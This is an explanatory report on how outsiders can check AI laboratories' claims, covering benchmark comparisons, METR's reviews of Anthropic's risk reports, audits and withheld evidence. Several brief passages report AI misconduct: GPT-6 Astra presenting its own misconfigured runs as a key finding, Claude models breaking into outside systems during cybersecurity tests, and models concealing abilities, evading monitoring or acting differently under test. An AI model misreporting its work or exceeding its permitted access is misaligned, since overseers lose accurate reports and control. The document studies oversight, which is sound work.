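GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model, shows nearly the same pattern as DeepSeek's model, so the table doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained its model on the public questions. GPT-5.4 mini was only 2 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public benchmarks, but 14 behind on the hacking puzzles and 19 behind on PortBench. Most current models do well on the public tests, so those tests no longer distinguish between them. One of the mathematics tests has only 30 problems, so a 3-point gap on it is about one problem.

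DeepSeek's figures may be accurate. CAISI reran one of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, a set of graduate-level science questions, and got the same result. But tests on other tasks did not support DeepSeek's broader claim that its model was level with the leading ones.

### How nine scores become eight months

CAISI combined the benchmarks using item response theory, a method developed for school and psychological tests. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

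1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of success. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded successes and failures. Because the method estimates how hard each task is, it can put models on one scale even if some took different tests. CAISI used 16 benchmarks and 35 models for its comparison over time.

CAISI then scaled the ratings so that each 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro (800 points) solves half the time, Opus 4.6 (999) should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 (1260) about 93%. CAISI plotted the ratings against release dates and found that the best Chinese models tended to trail the best American ones by roughly eight months.

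The method assumes that one number describes a model's ability at everything, which is more convenient for comparing countries than for buying a model. CAISI weighted the five fields equally, but a firm that needs only mathematics could reasonably prefer DeepSeek V4 Pro to Opus 4.6, which scored lower on all three mathematics tests. Other indexes have the same limitation. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164 on an overall index, but 164 to Fable's 167 on software engineering.

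### The objection to CAISI as a tester

DeepSeek could fairly object that outsiders can't inspect the private tests. It could also object that CAISI, though independent of DeepSeek, belongs to the government of a country whose companies compete with DeepSeek. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, said it was clear that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

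Several facts make the V4 result worth taking seriously anyway. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results. The gap was as large on the abstract puzzles, which the ARC Prize Foundation built, as on CAISI's own test. CAISI also published findings that favoured DeepSeek, including that V4 Pro cost less to run on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model CAISI considered a fair match on price and ability.

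Publishing the private tests would let others inspect them, but developers could then train on them. CAISI could instead publish each test after retiring it, or let a neutral laboratory examine a random sample of the tasks. Open benchmarks can also be flawed. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one, found three flawed and had too little information to judge the other four.

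Because V4 Pro is open-weight, a buyer who distrusts both governments, such as a ministry in Brazil, could instead test it on its own computers with cases that neither DeepSeek nor CAISI has seen.

### The comparison with GLM-5.2

CAISI's next test of a Chinese model partly confirmed its developer's claims. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and called it the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks. It also said the model's ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 when the models used a similar number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). CAISI agreed in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. But GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8. Overall, CAISI rated it close to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

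Z.ai's claim was about standard benchmarks, which do not include PortBench, so the PortBench result alone would not refute it. But GLM-5.2 also trailed on SWE-Bench Verified, a widely used public test of fixing software bugs, scoring 75% against 87%. CAISI warns that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, tools and token limits.

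When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt from Z.ai that told the model to explain its answer, state it exactly and say how confident it was. Without the prompt, the scores were 5–10% lower. A school that enters its own questions without the prompt may also get lower scores.

The American models in this comparison also differed from the ones customers use. CAISI ran its capability tests with some safeguards switched off to measure the most the models could do, which is the right choice for a government that wants to know how dangerous a model could be. The public versions have those safeguards on, so a security firm that rents Opus 4.8 may find that it refuses some of the hacking tasks it solved for CAISI. An outside researcher who tries to reproduce the scores with the public version may fail for the same reason.

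### A score from a version nobody could download

When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised that one of them, Maverick, ranked second on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and said so in the announcement. The version that the public could download joined the ranking a few days later and came 32nd. The site's operators said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their rules.

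The votes for the experimental version were real, and a reader who noticed the label could have asked about it, but most buyers would have assumed that they were downloading the model ranked second.

Differences in settings can be harder to spot than differences in version. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, writes that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a test of interactive reasoning using an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while OpenAI's launch chart compared it with older models tested under less favourable conditions. MindStudio concedes that the adapter may reflect how customers use the product. If it does, 99.9% is a reasonable figure to publish, but the lead over the older models is not a fair measure of progress until they are tested under the same conditions.

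### Useful work, graded by hand

Most buyers want a model to do work that has no answer key, such as writing a report that a manager would accept. Epoch AI tested models on its own work, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Its staff graded the output against the list of requirements they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

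Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models reached that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so a buyer who relied on the index would have considered them interchangeable. On Epoch's own work, however, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points lower than Fable 5.2.

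A score of 65% does not mean that the model saves 65% of the work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which covers an earlier round, describes how GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Its report might have met many items on the rubric, but the main result would have misled anyone who used it without checking.

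Epoch also removes tasks that models can do. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks makes sense for tracking what remains difficult, but it also partly explains the finding of no acceptable work. A firm that needs many basic charts would get better results.

The 17-point gap between the two models is also less certain than it looks. The October round had 11 tasks. If the November round had the same number, and the gap varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0 to 34 points.

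Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) got a different winner with another set of tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, they ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, though they found it weak at software engineering. They deliberately left out fields such as government and real estate, where they expect the best models to matter less. The larger test is therefore not automatically the better guide, and while a bank may learn more from GDPx, a small research group may learn more from Epoch.

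Epic's original sepsis model likewise did much better at some hospitals than at others. A benchmark index, like the AUC in Epic's information sheet, is a real measurement made on someone else's cases. Epoch, like the Michigan researchers, ran the product on its own cases and judged it by its own standard. The main difference is that a hospital's records usually show who had sepsis, while an office has to write down what makes a report acceptable.

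A buyer can run a small version of Epoch's test. It could use 30 jobs that its staff recently finished and never published, since a model may have been trained on published work. The model gets the instructions and files the staff started with. Colleagues then grade the model's work and the original without knowing which is which. People rather than a model should do the grading, because Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

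### The dispute over the CRISPR-like discovery

Claims of scientific discovery are harder still to check, because a discovery happens only once. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system that occurs next to a series of DNA repeats. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Anthropic said its scientists had given "only high-level direction". Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reported that about 950 AI agents had searched a huge DNA database and that Anthropic did not yet know what the system does.

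Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, challenged that account. He said the finding matched unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude while using it (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested (Hunt, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026).

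The dispute makes part of Anthropic's claim more credible, because if two teams found the same pattern, it is probably in the DNA. Other biologists can check that in public databases once they know which sequences to look for.

Establishing whether Claude found it autonomously is much harder. A match could mean that two groups searched the same data well, that someone at Anthropic steered the agents towards a promising family of enzymes, or that information leaked from one project to the other. To tell these apart, an outsider would need every instruction Anthropic's scientists gave, the list of candidates the agents proposed, and the reasons for choosing this one. If the agents proposed 200 candidates and a biologist recognised the interesting one, the biologist did an important part of the work.

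Without those records, Mestre's suspicion about human guidance is a guess, and outsiders have to take Anthropic's word about its training data.

A new test could partly settle the question. A laboratory with an unpublished finding that nobody there had typed into an AI system could give the agents the relevant database and a general instruction. An outside team would run the search ten times and count how often the agents reached the finding. This would measure what Claude can do now, even if people never agree on what happened in September.

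### What to ask about a launch claim

Some launch claims include task times as well as scores, and buyers can use both. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI got the times from "latency simulations", so they may differ from what a customer would measure.

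The questions below cover what a buyer needs to know about any such claim.

| Topic | Question for the laboratory | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Is the tested model the one on sale? | Llama 4 Maverick ranked second in one version and 32nd in another. |
| Settings | What prompt, tools and safeguards did the test use, and did rival models get the same? | GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without Z.ai's prompt. |
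| Attempts | How many times did the model try each task, and is the score for the first try, the average or the best? | The best of several tries can make an unreliable model look dependable. |
| Cost | How much time and money did each task take? | A model can be too slow or expensive for the buyer's work at the settings that earned its best score. |
| Human help | What did people suggest, correct or select along the way? | A finished proof or discovery does not show who did which part. |
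| Failures | Which other tasks did the laboratory try, and what went wrong? | Without the failures, a buyer can't work out a success rate. |

Cost and speed can decide the purchase. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score on another index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. The model may be cheap for reviewing a contract overnight, but it would be too slow to answer a customer waiting on the phone.

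If a laboratory won't answer, a buyer can test the model on its own work. The buyer can then control the version, settings and attempts, and measure the cost and failures directly. Running 30 jobs three times each at $26.54 would cost about $2,400. Grading the 90 results and the 30 originals, at 20 minutes each, would take 40 hours of staff time. Only the laboratory can say how much human help went into its showcase results.

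## What can be checked when a model or its evidence is withheld?

A buyer who doubts a laboratory's scores can test the model on 30 of its own jobs, but only if the laboratory sells the model. Anthropic's most capable model in July 2026, which the company calls Model 2, was available only to its own staff. Customers also can't test claims about a laboratory itself, such as how closely it monitors its AI agents. In both cases, outsiders have to rely on people the laboratory gives access to.

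### Why laboratories withhold models and evidence

A company may withhold a model because some of its abilities would be dangerous if misused. At the start of September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. It planned a broad release but at first limited the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A company may also withhold evidence for security reasons, because a list of what its monitoring misses would help people evade it. Laboratories may also want to protect trade secrets. When Anthropic removed material from an outside assessment in November 2026, it said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

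A laboratory could give any of these reasons sincerely or to hide a bad result, and readers of the public version couldn't tell which.

Testers can't replicate a result without running the model. Even if they can run it, they can't replicate a claim such as "catastrophic harm is unlikely", because it is about events that haven't happened. The company supports such a claim with a chain of arguments, and most of the records behind those arguments exist only inside the company.

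### Four substitutes for replication

| Form of access | What outsiders get | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised testing | Use of the model on the laboratory's computers, often before release | That the model can do certain tasks | The most it can do, and how the company uses it |
| Review of internal evidence | Unredacted reports, written answers and staff interviews | Whether the company's conclusion follows from its evidence | Whether the company left anything out |
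| Evaluators inside the company | Accounts on internal systems over a long period | Whether the records match the company's account | Anything beyond the access they have |
| Confirmation by a government body | Confidential briefings or data | That officials with their own experts accept the claim | Their reasons, if these stay secret |

METR, the research group that ran the trials of coding tools, has used the first three. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But METR could not establish the upper limit of the model's abilities, because that requires more tasks hard enough for the model to fail than METR had ready. METR concluded, partly from a small amount of information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and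 reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

Reviewers of internal evidence can find errors that no test of the model would reveal. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report with METR for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In a later review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk.

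METR would probably have rejected the conclusion about Opus 4.6 if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A headline saying that METR "agreed with Anthropic" would be accurate but would omit METR's view that the company had not proved its case.

Evaluators working inside the company can look for what a report leaves out. According to a Japanese news site (Akinai, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it was giving six METR staff company computers, office space, and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team.

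An earlier exchange between Anthropic and METR shows why access to records can help. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while gathering records for METR, staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

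An outsider reading a random sample of transcripts would almost certainly have missed all four incidents. If each incident took up one transcript, an outsider who read 10,000 of the 481 million would have had about one chance in 12,000 of seeing any of them. Evaluators therefore need the company's search tools and a complete list of its records.

Government bodies can see material that a company would never give a private group. They can also keep their methods secret, and then the public learns little when a model passes. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models' abilities but did not release it. CAISI, by contrast, published its benchmark results for DeepSeek's model, so readers could see where the model had done well.

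### METR's review of a claim about misalignment

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risk of catastrophe from its models. One part covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated this risk "low" as of 15 July, up from "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

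Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds the case from eight claims. Three of them carry much of the argument:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
- If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, safeguards such as monitoring would probably help to prevent it.

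Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe the review as relatively lightweight. They read only the internal version of the report, because Anthropic had engaged them before it offered evaluators wider access. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

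METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to give the models good aims. A model that can't carry out a long and complicated attack poses little danger, even if its aims are bad and nobody is watching closely. But this reason for confidence gets weaker as Anthropic builds more capable models.

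METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. In the New York subway pilot, nobody knew how many weapons the scanners had missed, and Anthropic's search for hidden misalignment likewise means little without an estimate of how often it would succeed. A laboratory can estimate this by training some models to have a hidden harmful goal, mixing them with ordinary ones and counting how many its investigators identify. A high success rate would still be only partial evidence, since a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

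The internal report included examples that Anthropic had removed from the public one. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report could have learned this only because METR was free to say so.

### More access, less to publish

Two weeks later METR published a much deeper assessment, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Under new redaction rules, Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether the missing material was important to the findings.

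| METR's work | What METR saw | What readers could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment claim, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | METR's text had no redactions, but the examples in the internal report stayed private |
| Assessment of research speed, November 2026 | The internal report and extensive other data | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

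METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. That is much better than silent editing, such as the deletions from the public report on Evolv's scanner. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement, and another expert might have read the redacted evidence differently, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

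A public summary can mislead without being false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet" by a factor of 2. The internal report gave a best estimate slightly under 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also said a true figure above 2 was plausible. Using one of Anthropic's indicators, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

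The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in such an estimate, so "not yet" makes the company sound more safely below the mark than the estimate can show. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

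### The secret weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies describe them as flaws in the underlying mathematics that have always existed, and say they are not an immediate threat to the public. The statement does not name the affected algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods and the exact timelines of the discoveries.

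In this case, secrecy protects everyone who uses the affected systems. It also means that outside mathematicians can't check the claim.

Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). It too saw no immediate threat. The agency learned of the discovery from a US government briefing, so its view is not fully independent of the US government's. But it is part of an intelligence service with expert codebreakers, and it had no obvious reason to vouch for two American companies.

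US officials were less consistent. On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) adds that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both could be true if the danger is serious but some way off, or if it mainly affects secrets that must be kept for decades.

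The companies' behaviour is also evidence. Both brought forward their own systems' switch to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics, from several years away to the first half of 2027, and that is a lot of work to do just for publicity. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and called it "a big deal". Prince advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two widely used methods, could be at risk. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard version of RSA, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

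The combined evidence makes it very likely that the weaknesses are real. It doesn't show how much easier they make an attack, or how much of the work the models did without help.

A laboratory can prove that some attacks work without revealing how. Suppose it claims it can forge digital signatures of a certain kind. An outside cryptographer creates a new pair of keys, keeps the private one, and sends the laboratory the public one with a message to sign. If the laboratory returns a valid signature, it has almost certainly broken the scheme, since nobody could produce one by guessing. One success is enough because the claim is only that the system can do the task at least once.

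The method works only for attacks that require little enough computation to run. A discovery that cut the time an attack needs from a trillion years to a million years would be important to cryptographers, but nobody could demonstrate it at full size. The challenge would also reveal which scheme was weak, so the laboratories might have to take the challenge in front of government cryptographers only.

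Anthropic was much more open about earlier discoveries. In July 2026 it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so naming the algorithms put nobody at risk. Anyone could confirm the HAWK result by running the attack for a few hours on a weaker version of the scheme.

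A hospital or bank doesn't need to settle any of this before acting, because switching to the new standards would be worthwhile even if the claim turned out to be exaggerated. The US government already wanted organisations to switch because of the threat from future quantum computers, and the joint statement says the new standards are unaffected.

### When testers depend on the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on frontier laboratories to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to employees'. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. A bank can't send its supervisors away, but Gyges argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority the evaluator METR has over it. METR is also small, and it acknowledges that some of its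 staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

Gyges is right about the lack of authority. The argument about social ties is harder to judge. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence, survey and description of its research speed, which a tester eager to please would probably have avoided. But METR has accepted the company's main conclusion each time, and outsiders can't tell whether a reviewer with weaker ties to the company would have done the same. A second reviewer with the same access and no such ties could help settle this.

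Evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

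The three dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

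An outsider can't decide between these accounts without seeing the messages and the policies. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees may now hesitate to answer evaluators' questions. Laboratories could reduce this problem by writing down in advance what staff may share with evaluators and providing a private channel for questions about unclear cases. Evaluators could also report how many people refused an interview.

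### Proposals for auditing AI laboratories

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and colleagues define an audit as a rigorous check of a company's practices and its safety and security claims by a third party with secure access to non-public information. They propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how thorough an audit was. The lowest covers audits of particular systems over a limited time. The highest requires continuous checks that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors.

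The levels would help readers because "independently audited" can describe very different work. METR based its October review on one internal document, so it could not have detected a well-written false statement in that document. Anthropic accidentally overlooked its fourth hacking incident, and a dishonest company could deliberately omit one. To withstand deception, an audit would need records that the company cannot filter, such as logs sent straight from its servers to the auditor.

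Such audits would be expensive and intrusive, and an auditor with copies of everything would be an attractive target for spies. The highest level therefore makes sense only for the few companies whose models could do the most harm.

Amodei went further in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. Such a law could give evaluators the authority that Gyges says METR lacks. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to control. The worry has some basis, since a large laboratory can afford audits that would ruin a small one. Lawmakers could limit the problem by applying the rules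 only to models above a certain capability level. The independent verification organisations that several states are considering could supply some of the auditors.

### The White House Accord

The US government has chosen a voluntary approach for now. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). On 3 December, the White House announced that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to a set of dates, which Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

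| Deadline | What is due |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Each company forms an internal safety team and hires an outside auditor |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls |

The auditors are due a month before the standards. A company could meet the first deadline by hiring a firm to read its policies, without letting anyone test a model or search a log. The standards will be useful to outsiders only if they settle several points:

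- whether the audit covers models that the company uses only internally;
- which records and staff the auditor can reach without asking permission each time;
- what the auditor may publish, and whether it can disclose that the company removed something;
- who can dismiss the auditor, and what happens after a bad report.

Critics of voluntary oversight can point out that each company hires its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment there. The accord would also impose no legal penalty on an AI company that ignored a bad report, though the FTC might take an interest if the company broke a public promise.

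The companies are reasonably concerned about secrets. All six compete in AI, and an auditor that worked for two of them could carry valuable information from one to the other, even by accident. Separate teams and secure rooms would reduce that risk. Anthropic and OpenAI also noted in their joint statement that other countries have AI laboratories too, and an audit that delays only American models would not affect theirs. That is a reason to keep audits quick and seek similar rules abroad, but it doesn't explain why an audit of a model already in use should stay secret.

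The six companies could answer some of these questions before the January standards. When they name their auditors, they could publish the contract terms on access, redaction and dismissal.
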